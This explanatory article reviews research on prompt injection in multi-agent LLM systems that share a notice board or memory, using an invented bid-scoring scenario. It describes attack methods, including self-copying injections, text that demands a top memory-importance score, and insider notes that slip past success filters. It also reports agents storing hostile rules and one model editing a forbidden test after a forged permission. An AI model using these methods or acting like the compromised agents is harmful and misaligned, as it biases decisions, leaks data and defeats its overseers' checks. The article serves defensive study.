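# Prompt injection through shared notice boards: how one compromised AI agent can bias the others

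## Notice boards, pipelines and compromised agents

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model. The attacker steers the model by putting text where the model will read it. Early cases involved single chatbots, but many newer systems divide a task among several agents. An agent is a language model that acts over several steps and has a role, instructions and usually some tools, such as a search function, a file reader or an email account. Agents form a pipeline when their outputs feed one another and end in one decision or product. Some pipelines also give their agents a shared notice board, which engineers more often call a blackboard or message board, where they can leave notes during the task. These notes, or posts, can reach every agent that reads the board. An attacker who controls or misleads one agent can therefore try to influence the others through that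 agent's posts.

### Instructions and data in one window

A language model works from its context window, the text it receives in one call. Partway through a task, an agent's window holds the developer's description of its role, the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and whatever its tools have returned. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent reasons about the state of the task, calls a tool, adds the result to its window as an observation, and repeats these steps until the task ends. When the agent opens an email or a supplier's brochure, that text therefore enters the same sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models process) as the developer's instructions.

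Developers put markers between the parts of the text to show which came from the system, the user or a tool, and they train models to give those parts different weight, but this learned tendency can fail. The same attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others, runs over all of the text. Language models in general use have no barrier as firm as the one that lets a database accept a customer's name as a value and never execute it as a command.

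*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker steers a model through content that it reads during a task. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues instead planted text in sources that an application would fetch by itself, and steered both Bing's GPT-4 chat and test applications of their own. Text on a web page that no human visitor could see was enough to affect the assistant in the browser's sidebar. The paper demonstrates the attacks but reports no success rates, and newer models have long since replaced the ones it tested, so it now matters mainly for its concepts. For example, Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a model could write an injection into a memory that other applications share, which is close to a notice board.

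In cross-agent injection, the steering text reaches its victim through another agent. The victim reads what looks like ordinary output from another part of the same system and never opens the hostile document. In Prompt Infection, a self-copying variant, each agent passes the text on.

Some systems separate their agents more than others. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) attacks a simulated robot system in which a planner, an actor and a verifier all read one shared prompt. By default, a single model call picks an action for every robot, so hostile text in one robot's observations is already in the context window used to choose actions for all of them. Agents that share a notice board have separate context windows, and hostile text has to spread from one to another through a post.

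### From Hearsay-II to language-model boards

The idea of a shared board is about fifty years old. In *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*, Nii (1986) names Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system developed between 1971 and 1976, as the first blackboard system. Its builders at Carnegie-Mellon University wanted it to understand spoken sentences from a vocabulary of about a thousand words, but no single kind of knowledge was enough to determine what a speaker had said. For example, "till" and "tell" might be equally likely from the sound alone, and the system would then need grammar or context to choose between them.

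*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes a system of independent programs, called knowledge sources, that each waited for a certain condition and then acted. They worked together through hypotheses on a shared blackboard, which any of them could add or modify, and did not call one another. Each entry had a level (syllable, word, phrase), a label from that level's set, its position in the utterance and a credibility rating. One knowledge source rated every new or altered hypothesis, and a scheduler chose which program ran next. The final system interpreted 90 per cent of its test sentences correctly.

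Notice-board systems have allowed open writing from the start. It did little harm in Hearsay-II because the same team wrote all the programs and because an entry could express so little. Some entries did steer other programs. For example, one knowledge source posted goals that limited how many words another would propose. But it could do so only in terms the designers had foreseen, and a hypothesis about a word could not contain a new rule for rating phrases.

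Language-model boards don't have that restriction. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), developers typically build them as a shared dictionary, a database or a structured document. Entries can be ordinary prose, which can hold a finding, a request or a rule. The guide's sample code takes an author's name with each entry and settles conflicts in favour of the entry with the higher confidence. Hearsay-II left the rating to a separate program, but if the writing agent supplies its own confidence figure, a compromised agent can win a conflict by claiming to be certain.

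*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) describes a detailed example. A control unit, itself a language model, reads the board and selects the agents for the next round. Each selected agent takes the whole board as its prompt and writes its output back. The agents have no memories of their own, because the board keeps everything. They include a planner, a critic, a cleaner that removes useless posts and a decider that gives the final answer once the board holds enough to support one. If there is no answer after four rounds, all the agents propose one, and the system picks the proposal most similar to the rest.

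The system was slightly more accurate than its competitors, averaging 81.7 per cent across six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, against 80.6 for the best of the other multi-agent systems in the main comparison and 80.1 for a single Qwen model that reasoned step by step. It also used fewer tokens than most of its competitors on the one benchmark where Han and Zhang compared token use. These experiments measured accuracy and token use. For security, the important feature is the reading rule, which puts whatever one agent posts in public into the context window of every agent that the control unit selects afterwards, for as long as the post stays up.

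Other systems use the board differently. In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (2025), a central agent posts requests and subordinate agents decide for themselves whether to respond. *ARIADNE* (2026) describes a system for writing competition programs in which the blackboard accumulates hypotheses, constraints and partial results that all agents build on. In *Terrarium* (2025), a system by Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues for testing attacks on agents, agents can add posts but not erase them.

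Notice boards normally carry requests and constraints, so a reader (an uncompromised agent that takes posts into its context window before it works) cannot ignore every post that sounds like an instruction. A compromised agent can exploit this. A reader may treat the compromised agent's post as a claim to check, or may read it as policy, meaning a standing rule about how to do the task.

### Boards, handoffs and long-term memory

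Agents can also share text without a board. In a handoff, one agent passes its output directly to the next. Agents can store text in a long-term shared memory, where they or other agents may look it up in later jobs.

| Channel | Who can write | Who reads | How long the text lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | The agent that has just finished its step | The next agent | One step, unless the receiver repeats it |
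| Notice board | Any agent with posting rights | Every agent that consults the board | The rest of the task, unless someone removes it |
| Long-term shared memory | Any agent with write access, in any job | Any agent whose query retrieves the entry | Across jobs, until someone deletes it |

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, separates message transfer from state propagation. In state propagation, an agent writes text into a store and the text later affects another agent or another run. A handoff is a form of message transfer, while boards and memories are forms of state propagation. Their common danger is that influence can return after the exchange that produced it has ended.

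To poison agents' long-term memory, an attacker must get an entry retrieved, a step that a notice board may not have. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) gives the condition for a knowledge base *K* that several agents share. The search for the target query *q\** must return the attacker's added entry *k\**: *k\** ∈ Retrieve(*K* ∪ {*k\**}, *q\**). So the attacker has to guess what the victims will look up and write an entry that matches. On a board that every agent reads in full, as in Han and Zhang's system, the attacker has no query to match.

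Attacks through an agent's memory can last longer than those through a notice board. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, separates attacks that take effect within one session from those that cross sessions. A hostile document that corrupts an agent's long-term memory may alter its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated job. Chu found no benchmark that tests cross-session attacks. A notice board that nobody clears between jobs also becomes a long-term memory in practice, so the distinction depends as much on maintenance as on design.

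### Three ways in

A hostile post can appear on a board in three ways, and they give the attacker different powers.

An honest agent may read a document that contains an injection and post what it leads the agent to post, while otherwise continuing its normal task. The attacker is outside the system and controls only the document. The injection has to influence that agent, and the agent's post, which may paraphrase what the attacker wanted, then has to influence the agents that read it.

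An agent may instead have hostile instructions from the start, because someone has altered its prompt, tampered with its model or connected their own agent to the system. Such an agent can adapt, for example by answering a critic's objection or posting again after a cleaner deletes its note. Experimenters can easily create this case by writing a malicious prompt, but the success rate they measure applies only after an agent has been compromised, and doesn't show how often a document could compromise one.

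An outsider with access to the store can edit the board directly, without compromising any agent. Depending on the access, the intruder may be able to forge an author's name, delete honest posts or change old ones. In a design without private memories, the intruder can also alter the agents' records of their own earlier reasoning.

Yang and colleagues call these an external adversary, a member adversary and an infrastructure adversary. They add a user-level adversary, who attacks through an authorised user's interface. They also warn that an attacker's position alone does not determine what the attacker can do, so a study has to state both position and capabilities. A result for an infrastructure adversary, for example, may greatly overstate what a bidder could achieve with a brochure.

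### A changed judgement as the harm

The best-known attacks on multi-agent systems aim at theft or intrusion. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) planted a single injection in a public database table and got a chain of agents to email employees' social security numbers to an outside address, although access controls barred the attacker from those records. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) demonstrated control-flow hijacking, in which hostile content such as a false error message leads a system's agents to run the attacker's code. A malicious web page achieved this in 45 to 64 per cent of attempts, averaged across models.

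Biasing an agent's judgement is a different kind of harm from triggering an unauthorised action, and it is easy to miss. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* treats an agent as a function *f* of an input *x* and a system state *s*. An attacker appends text to the input, which makes it *x′*. The paper defines this as a prompt injection attack if *f*(*x′*, *s*) ≠ *f*(*x*, *s*) and the new output includes a tool call that the agent has no authority to make. An agent that scores a bid too generously meets only the first condition, because it has authority to score bids. Permission checks would not catch this. Greshake and colleagues did list this harm in 2023 under manipulated content, where their examples included false summaries and hidden sources.

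Bias is also harder to measure. Naik and colleagues could count an attack as successful when the right numbers arrived at the right address. A biased score looks like any other score, so an experimenter has to run the agent on the same case with and without the injected content and measure how far its judgement shifts. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, a single pair of runs is weak evidence.

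Yang and colleagues add that a change in behaviour counts as a security failure only if it violates a property stated in advance. They also require a comparison with the interaction removed for any claim about interaction. For a notice board, that means running the same case with the board switched off.

### The supplier example

Suppose a company uses five agents to score bids from suppliers. Each agent reads some of the supporting documents and scores every bid out of 100 on the company's written criteria. A decider, which may be another agent or a fixed formula, uses the five reports to pick a winner. The notice board holds notes on scoring, such as how to convert prices in a foreign currency or what to do about a missing certificate. The security goal is to keep the result dependent on the bids and the company's own criteria.

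One agent opens a document from Bidder B that contains an injection. The compromised agent then posts a scoring rule that sounds neutral but gives extra weight to a feature only Bidder B offers. The post bears the agent's name, and nothing in it links the rule to Bidder B. It has lost its provenance, the record of who wrote a text, from what source and with what authority. Triedman and colleagues describe the same effect in their attacks as laundering, where an adversary's request comes out looking like the trusted output of a trusted agent.

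An invented example shows why an attacker would want to use the board. Five agents would honestly give Bidder A 80 points and Bidder B 74, and the decider averages their scores. If the compromised agent raises its score for Bidder B to 100 and the other scores stay the same, Bidder B averages 79.2 and still loses. If the posted rule also leads the other four agents to raise their scores for Bidder B by two points, to 76, Bidder B averages 80.8 and wins, though a rise of just over one point each would have been enough.

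## How a compromised agent's text gets onto the board and stays there

In the supplier example, a scoring rule from Bidder B's brochure ends up on the notice board under the name of one of the company's own agents. It gets there by passing from the brochure into the agent's context window, then into something the agent writes, and then into the board's storage, and information about its origin is lost along the way.

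### From a document to a post

When the agent opens the brochure, the text arrives as the result of a tool call, usually between markers and next to a file name. At this point a careful model, or a filter that scans tool results, has enough information to work out that a bidder wrote the sentence about scoring. But the agent writes its post as new text, and the markers and file name stay in its own context window, where the post's readers can't see them.

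Rewording can also remove the signs that make an injection look suspicious. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, planted hostile rules in the memory files of coding assistants. One rule promoted a credit card. Claude Opus 4.7 said it treated this rule as an injection because it was about finance but appeared in a file on general behaviour, it contradicted a separate instruction to stay neutral between brands, and its wording stressed its importance. Gadgil and colleagues caution that a model's explanation may not be the real reason it refused. If an agent had restated the rule in plain prose on a board full of similar notes, only the contradiction would have remained as a clue.

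The software then stores the post, typically with the agent's name. The name correctly identifies who wrote the post but doesn't show where the rule came from. Even a record of every document the agent had read beforehand would not link a particular sentence to a particular document, because the model draws on everything in its context window at once.

Some systems rewrite stored text, which can remove the name of the agent that wrote it. A cleanup step may merge several posts into one, or a memory module may turn a finished task into general advice. *Zombie Agents* (2026) describes a similar case for a single agent that works across sessions. While handling a support ticket, the agent reads a web page containing an attacker's text, and its memory update stores part of that text as a reusable procedure. Days later, another user opens an unrelated ticket, and the agent retrieves the procedure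 to save time, with the attacker's text now looking like the agent's own know-how.

An agent can even give hostile text a higher status without obeying it. In another test by Gadgil and colleagues, a file of project preferences contained an instruction to install an outdated software package with known security flaws. GPT-5.2 never ran the installation, so the attack's success rate was 0 per cent. But in one case it reworded the instruction as a short note on testing and moved it into the file that its system loads at the start of every session.

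### Prompt Infection and exact copying

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed early on that injected text can pass through a whole chain of agents. The attack made each agent copy the injection in full, rather than relying on an agent to restate a rule in its own words.

The injected text had four parts. The first made the agent drop its original instructions, and the second gave it tasks that could vary with its role and tools. The third was a running note that collected information as the text moved along the chain of agents, and the fourth made each agent repeat the whole text in its output.

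In the test systems, the first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and later agents worked as strategist, summariser, editor and writer. The agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. For scams, false content and malicious links, the attack succeeded if the last agent gave the user the attacker's message without the injection itself. Data theft required at least three compromised agents: one to read the document, one to open a database and one to write code that sent the records away.

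Lee and Tiwari compared two ways of passing messages. Under global messaging, every agent saw the full message history, much as it would on a shared board. Under local messaging, an agent saw only part of what its predecessors had written. They also compared the self-copying text with a simpler injection that got the first agent to pass on a single command.

Under global messaging, the self-copying text generally did better than the simpler injection for scams, false content and malicious links. Its success rate was 13.92 per cent higher with GPT-4o, and it was 209 per cent more effective with GPT-3.5 Turbo. For data theft, the simpler injection did better by an average of 8.48 per cent once the chain had more than three agents, probably because copying a long text interfered with a complicated task. Under local messaging, the self-copying text's success rate was about 20 per cent lower than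 under global messaging, and the simpler injection had difficulty spreading beyond two agents. These figures are all comparisons, and none gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

Under local messaging, the infection stops spreading if one agent fails to pass it on, but under global messaging, later agents can still read the original text after an agent in between has ignored it. A notice board gives an attacker the same advantage as global messaging, so a posted rule doesn't need to copy itself as long as it stays up.

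GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted the infection more often than the stronger GPT-4o, partly because it was less able to carry out the injected instructions. Among failed attacks with the self-copying text, Lee and Tiwari found that GPT-4o had ignored the injection in 66 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5 Turbo in only 9 per cent. GPT-3.5 Turbo more often did nothing, returned an error or garbled the copy.

Lee and Tiwari also tested how long the text would last in memory. They simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one compromised agent. Each agent had a private memory and recalled three entries at a time, based on relevance, recency and an importance score from 1 to 10 that a language model assigned. GPT-4o gave the injected text alone an average score of 1.94, and the infection died out after three turns. When the text also included an instruction to give it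 a top score, GPT-4o scored it 10 every time. The infection then reached every agent in a town of ten by turn 4.7 and in a town of 20 by turn 6.3.

If a language model decides which entries stay, the entries can influence the decision. This may be a weak point in Han and Zhang's blackboard, where the cleaner that removes useless posts is a language model that reads them.

Later work doesn't rely on direct messages between agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies personal assistants that have private memories and never contact each other, but whose users exchange ordinary documents. One assistant reads a poisoned report, stores the hostile instruction in its memory and later writes it into a new document, which another user's assistant then reads.

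The attack was hard to copy exactly over this route. The assistants summarised, paraphrased or left out parts of the text, so it degraded at every step. The main version of the attack therefore asked each assistant to remember only the attacker's goal and a short instruction to send new documents through an outside service, which inserted a fresh copy of the full text. This version reached 60 to 80 per cent of agents in larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, through chains of up to eight steps. Strict limits on outgoing connections would block the service. The researchers also used an AI agent to tune the text separately for each model by studying failures and revising it. The results therefore reflect what a persistent attacker can achieve, and an ordinary injection would probably spread less.

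Degradation is a smaller problem for an attacker who only wants to bias a judgement. A self-copying attack stops when the instruction to copy drops out, but a scoring rule can lose most of its wording in one restatement and still favour Bidder B.

### Why a successful task is a poor filter

Some systems keep only the records of tasks that went well, so that agents learn from good work. Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested whether a hostile insider could exploit this in a team of three agents. The team answered multiple-choice questions over two rounds of discussion and chose each answer by majority vote. One agent was hostile from the start and could influence the shared memory only through what it wrote in the discussion.

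In the basic version, the system stored a whole discussion if the team's answer was correct. Before each new question, it showed all the agents the three most similar stored discussions. The insider knew one future question and the wrong answer it wanted the team to give. It chose up to three earlier questions on similar subjects, solved them normally and added a note to its response. The note described the future question, offered a false correction for it and limited the correction to questions that fitted the description.

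The filter fails because of that limit. The system checks whether the team answered the current question correctly, but the note is about a different question and doesn't change the current answer, so the system stores it along with everything else. The compromised agent even has a reason to help the team answer correctly, since its note is kept only if the team succeeds.

This was also a stricter filter than most real systems could have, because success was checked against the benchmark's answer key. A company that scores bids has no answer key, so if it archived its notice board after every purchase that seemed to go well, it would keep the rule that favoured Bidder B.

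Ahn and Chang measured storage, retrieval and influence separately. The agents in the main experiments ran on gpt-5.4-nano. The rates cover only questions that the agent team answered correctly without an attack. G-Memory, the other memory design, organises past work into a hierarchy and shows the agents one successful discussion and three general insights.

| Question set and memory | Whole attack | Note stored | Retrieved, if stored | Attacker's answer, if retrieved |
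|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (reasoning), basic | 32.5% | 98.8% | 86.6% | 38.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, G-Memory | 22.2% | 95.1% | 55.8% | 41.9% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions), basic | 79.5% | 100.0% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| TruthfulQA, G-Memory | 34.2% | 98.7% | 51.3% | 67.5% |
| MedMCQA (medicine), basic | 79.1% | 98.5% | 100.0% | 80.3% |
| MedMCQA, G-Memory | 39.5% | 94.7% | 58.3% | 71.4% |

The hostile notes were almost always stored, and G-Memory helped mainly by retrieving them less often. The attack was weakest on MMLU-Pro, where agents can work out the answer themselves. In the basic version, it was much stronger on questions that depend on knowledge. Scoring a bid may be closer to the knowledge questions, since a reader can't work out a company's scoring policy by reasoning alone.

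The same false correction was far less effective when the insider stated it during the discussion of the target question, without a stored note. The attack then worked on 3.6 per cent of MMLU-Pro questions, 18.1 per cent of TruthfulQA questions and 11.9 per cent of MedMCQA questions. With notes stored in the basic memory and no insider present at the end, it worked on 22.9, 60.2 and 49.3 per cent respectively. In one medical case, an honest agent acknowledged the evidence for the right answer but still followed the stored correction.

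Ahn and Chang attribute the difference to a change in provenance, because the stored claim looks like part of the team's successful experience rather than one agent's opinion. This is plausible, but timing and repetition also differed. The honest agents saw the stored note before they had formed an answer, and up to three records could repeat it, whereas the direct claim came from one agent after the others had already answered once.

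Ahn and Chang also had a separate agent audit the discussions afterwards, and counted an attack as defeated if the auditor flagged any of the planting questions or the target question. In the basic version, the audit cut the attack's success rate from 79.5 to 45.8 per cent on TruthfulQA, but only from 79.1 to 67.2 per cent on MedMCQA, where the false claims were hard to check from the discussion alone. In all of these tests, the insider knew the order of the questions and exactly which one it wanted to affect, which an attacker on a live system may not know.

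### Instructions that models refuse but leave in place

Hostile text can also stay in a store because nobody removes it. Gadgil and colleagues studied this with agents working alone across several sessions. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted the hostile instructions in its files themselves, so their figures apply to text that is already in the store. In early attempts, they had found that outside content did not easily make agents write such text into their own memory files.

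Each repeated test had three sessions. In the first and third, the agent received a normal task that the hostile instruction could affect, and in the second it did unrelated work. The researchers recorded how often the agent obeyed and whether the instruction was still in the files at the end. One instruction disguised the exposure of a private login key as an audit requirement for new code, and another was the rule about the credit card. Each figure comes from ten trials.

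| Model | Key exposure: obeyed in first and last session | Still stored | Credit card: obeyed in first and last session | Still stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60%, 100% | 100% | 10%, 0% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0%, 0% | 100% | 0%, 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30%, 0% | 0% | 40%, 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0%, 0% | 20% | 100%, 90% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.7 never obeyed either instruction, but it left the key instruction in place in every trial and the credit-card instruction in nine out of ten. In one credit-card trial that Gadgil and colleagues describe, it warned the user and offered to delete the lines. That is sensible when the files belong to someone else, but an automated pipeline may have nobody to answer the offer. Gadgil and colleagues point out that a later session may run on a weaker model that obeys. GPT-5.2 sometimes followed the credit-card instruction, but it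 was more willing than Opus to edit the files, and none of its trials ended with the key instruction still stored.

The results for Haiku show that text can also persist by being copied into the project. Haiku wrote the key-reading code there in the first session. In the last session, according to Gadgil and colleagues, it found that code already there and became less suspicious. Deleting the original instruction at that point would have left the copy in the project, just as deleting a post does not undo work that readers have based on it. The rise from 60 to 100 per cent is uncertain, though. In a separate run of the first session alone, Haiku obeyed in 80 per cent of trials, so differences of 20 points can arise by chance.

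An experiment with groups of agents found a similar gap between recognising hostile text and removing it. Researchers ran eight small virtual worlds for 16 days, each with ten agents that could use tools, talk to each other and store memories. The agents ran on several models. The researchers hid malicious instructions in content, introduced false information and exposed agents' private memories to others. No world withstood all three attacks.

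Some agents recognised the malicious content and warned their neighbours, yet continued to interact with it. Some of the instructions ended up in agents' memories, and in one case a malicious address that agents had stored came back into use about 46 hours later. A test of a shared store can miss such delayed effects if it ends soon after the attack. A single case can't show how often these delays occur, and the researchers had designed the worlds to expose weaknesses. In the worlds that received false information, some agents acted on it or published it before checking it, and others could then receive it as fact.

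When an agent warns others by quoting a hostile rule or address so they can recognise it, the warning leaves another copy of the hostile text on the board.

### How a note becomes a standing rule

Text from outside does more lasting damage if an agent stores it as a rule for future work. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) follows this process in single agents across sessions. In one example, an imported note names the wrong company as the recipient of a reimbursement, and the agent stores this as the default for future expense summaries. The note is then removed, but the agent still names the wrong company when the user later asks for a routine summary.

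The benchmark has 288 cases, of which 192 hide the instruction in outside content and 96 present it as a message from a collaborator with few privileges. Wang and colleagues ran each case three times on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They removed the hostile content before the later session and checked that the new task did not mention the attacker's choice.

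When instructions were hidden in content, the agents stored the rule in 75 to 92 per cent of runs, depending on the system and model. They later followed a stored rule in 59 to 76 per cent of cases. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all exposures that led to both a stored rule and a changed decision, which was 49 to 63 per cent. On average, in about 56 per cent of the cases with a stored rule, the agent made the attacker's choice, completed the user's task and behaved normally throughout.

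These storage rates seem to conflict with the difficulty Gadgil and colleagues had getting outside content into memory files. The most likely explanation is that the user in the main MemHarmBench tests asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, with one follow-up request if the agent had not stored the rule. The user had authorised a change to memory without knowing what the content contained. The two studies also used different models and files, so this explanation remains untested. If it is right, notice boards may be more like the MemHarmBench tests, because developers often ask agents to post conventions that others will need.

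In a separate set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that agents stored the rule 25 to 30 percentage points more often when the promoted option fitted the user's request well. A hostile scoring rule on a board for scoring bids would fit very well. Labelling the rule as applying only to a different record reduced storage by 20 percentage points, but agents that stored it anyway still followed it in more than 60 per cent of cases.

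The rules lost their influence slowly. Using Claude Code, Wang and colleagues inserted four unrelated sessions between the exposure and the test. Among cases where the agent had stored the rule, the share in which it followed the rule fell from 70 to 60 per cent with GPT-5 and from 62.5 to 50 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Hostile content can also arrive in an image. In a smaller test with Claude Code and Claude Haiku 5.5, a seller's image on a web page contained a request that the agent remember a preference for the seller's product. The agent stored the preference in 52.5 per cent of cases and put the product first in 40 per cent of later rankings, compared with 2.5 per cent after a clean image.

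### Bias that spreads without an attacker

A shared store can also pass on a bias that nobody planted. In *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026), one agent answered questions while an evaluator that favored long answers chose the best of four attempts. The chosen answers went into a memory that a second agent consulted before answering new questions. No evaluator rewarded the second agent for length.

Liu measured the effect as the difference between the second agent's behaviour with the biased memory *M*<sub>b</sub> and with a clean memory *M*<sub>c</sub>:

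Γ = *D*(*A* with *M*<sub>b</sub>, *A* with *M*<sub>c</sub>)

Here *A* is the second agent and *D* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of scores would have to move, on average, to match the other. A value of zero means the biased memory made no difference. A test of a notice board needs the same comparison, with a hostile post in place of the biased memory.

With DeepSeek V4-Chat, Γ was 13.18 when the memory kept the answers without loss. The effect was detectable even when only 20 per cent of the stored answers were biased. But Γ was zero for the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro and in Liu's only test of Claude Sonnet 4.6. A preference for answers that cite authorities did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs, although an earlier run had suggested that it did.

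The evidence for this kind of spread is thin. It comes from one type of bias in one older model, and the main comparison used only 12 questions to fill the memory and six to test it. Liu's estimates for a fully biased memory also range from 6.8 to 13.2 in different parts of the study.

In Liu's study, Γ for length fell from 13.18 to 2.03 when a language model condensed the stored answers, presumably because summarizing shortens long answers. But condensing also raised the density of phrases such as "studies show" from 3.2 to 5.1 per 100 words. A cleaner that shortens posts on a notice board could therefore remove one bias while making another more prominent, although the extra density had no measurable effect on the second agent in the controlled runs.

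## Why other agents follow a posted notice as if it were policy

In the supplier example, the four honest agents have a colleague's scoring rule in their context windows, next to the company's criteria. Nobody has told them that a colleague is allowed to change how they score. Agents can still treat a post like this as a rule for three reasons. It may appear to be authorized, they may see other agents acting on it, or it may look like the newest or most detailed version of a rule they already have to apply.

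### The unclear rank of a colleague's post

Models learn to give different weights to system, user and tool text. These weights form an instruction hierarchy, a term from a 2024 paper by Eric Wallace and colleagues. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) summarizes the hierarchy's principle as requiring that system-level constraints prevail over conflicting content from users or third parties. Third-party content includes whatever the agent's tools return.

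Developers train the model on examples in which lower-ranked text contradicts higher-ranked text, and reward it for following the higher-ranked text. The model can still follow lower-ranked instructions that don't contradict anything ranked above them. For example, if the system text describes a travel-booking assistant and the user asks for answers in French, the assistant should answer in French.

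Another agent's post doesn't fit neatly into any of these ranks. The software still has to put it somewhere in the context window, and where it goes may have little to do with trust. Posts arrive as third-party text if an agent fetches the board with a tool, but as user text if the software pastes the board into each new request. In Han and Zhang's blackboard system, the whole board serves as the prompt. The same sentence can therefore rank differently in two systems, even though it is equally reliable in both.

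A post's content can make its rank even less clear. The user may have given one agent a genuine correction to pass on, so an instruction with the user's authority can appear in the lowest-ranked part of another agent's window. The system text may not clarify the post's rank. In Zhang's own experiments with a board, the system text stated that agents could read and write posts but not how much authority a post had.

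The hierarchy also applies only when instructions conflict. Suppose the company's criteria give 40 points to price, and a post tells the agents to ignore price. A well-trained model should detect the contradiction and keep to the criteria. But if the criteria give 15 points to "quality of support" and don't explain how to award them, a post that supplies a method doesn't contradict the criteria, so an agent can follow it without breaking the hierarchy.

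### Permission that nobody gave

Zhang tested what agents do when they receive a message that a forbidden action is now allowed. The experiment used seven software-repair tasks from an earlier benchmark, ImpossibleBench. Each task combined a real bug with a test that no correct repair could pass. An agent could fix the bug, but it could make the test pass only by editing the test file, which its instructions forbade. It was supposed to stop or ask a human for help instead.

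Each task came in four versions. The plain version told the agent that the test was contradictory and that editing it was forbidden. Two versions added that another agent had edited the test. In one, nobody had penalised that agent, and in the other, the edit had been blocked and reversed as a violation. The last version added a forged message, signed as the human in charge, that gave the agent permission to edit the test for this task only. The system text still forbade the edit.

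The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with one of two sets of instructions. Zhang's strict instructions made the test file off limits and warned that other agents' conduct did not count as permission. The benchmark's instructions didn't mention other agents but required the model to stop if it found a faulty test. Agents also had either limited tools, with which they had to write a formal patch to change a file, or open tools, which included a command line and a text editor. Zhang counted every edit to the test, even if the agent later undid it.

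The table gives the results for the version with a forged permission. An agent "considered" the edit if it treated the edit as a real option in its visible reasoning.

| Model | Strict instructions, limited tools | Strict instructions, open tools | Benchmark instructions, limited tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 7 edited, 1 considered | 2 of 7 edited, 5 considered | 0 of 4 edited |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6 edited | 0 of 7 edited | 0 of 7 edited |
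| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 7 edited | 0 of 2 edited, 2 considered | 1 of 5 edited, then undone |

None of the 150 valid runs of the other three versions led to an edit, but two edits by Sol are not many. If they had fallen at random among Sol's 25 runs with strict instructions and open tools, both would have been in the seven forged-permission runs about 7 per cent of the time. How often Sol considered the edit is stronger evidence. It did so in five of those seven runs and in none of the other 18, which would very rarely happen by chance.

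Sol complied only when it had open tools. These made the edit easier, but they also gave the agent wider abilities, so Zhang treats the link as an association rather than a proven cause. In one run, Sol went online, found the official repair for the bug and verified it, but then edited the test because of a message supported only by a signature.

Fable rejected the permission because its source could not override the system text, and Gemini mostly treated it as a trick. Under the strict instructions, Fable reported the problem to a human in all 53 of its runs across the four versions, but under the benchmark's instructions it did so in only six of 28 and otherwise tended to just stop. On a notice board, an agent that stops without reporting the problem would leave the others with no warning.

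Zhang put the forged permission in the first user message rather than on a board, so it carried a user's authority, which a board post may lack. A post might look routine, though, because it would appear among genuine notes from other agents. Zhang's experiment is evidence that a claimed permission can influence one recent model, but it does not measure how much a posted one would.

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing live agents that had email accounts, a chat server and lasting memory. Bau Lab (2026) describes a cruder failure of the same kind on the project's website, in which an agent accepted a false owner identity in a new channel, where it had no earlier context, and complied with the impostor. Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority, and many boards identify the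 poster only by a displayed name.

### What other agents are doing

Agents also take cues from what other agents do. PsyPost describes an earlier experiment with groups of models, starting with groups of 50. Each agent began with one of two meaningless opinions, labelled with random letters, and then repeatedly saw a list of the others' choices. Nobody told the agents to agree, but every group running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement.

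That choice had no right answer, so following the others did no harm. Some scoring conventions are similar. For example, it may matter little which day's exchange rate the company's agents use, as long as they all use the same one. Copying the other agents on such a point is sensible, but an attacker can exploit it.

When agents can check a claim, they don't simply copy it. In a separate set of runs, Zhang let teams of three agents work on the same repair tasks with a shared board. The agents could add posts but not change old ones, and reading and posting were optional. Some teams used only Sol, and others combined Sol, Fable and Gemini. The boards started with only a welcome message, and the agents wrote everything else.

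Usually one agent posted a diagnosis that pointed to a particular line of code, and the others inspected that line before endorsing the claim or changing course. Mixed teams identified the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for Sol-only teams. Zhang attributes this to the models' different contributions: Sol often made the first diagnosis, Fable stated rules and reported the problem to a human, and Gemini verified what the others had found.

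Agents can check posted facts more easily than posted rules. An agent can open a file and see whether a line of code is wrong, and a reader in the supplier example can confirm that a bid lacks a certificate. But that reader can't tell from the bids whether a posted scoring convention is really company policy.

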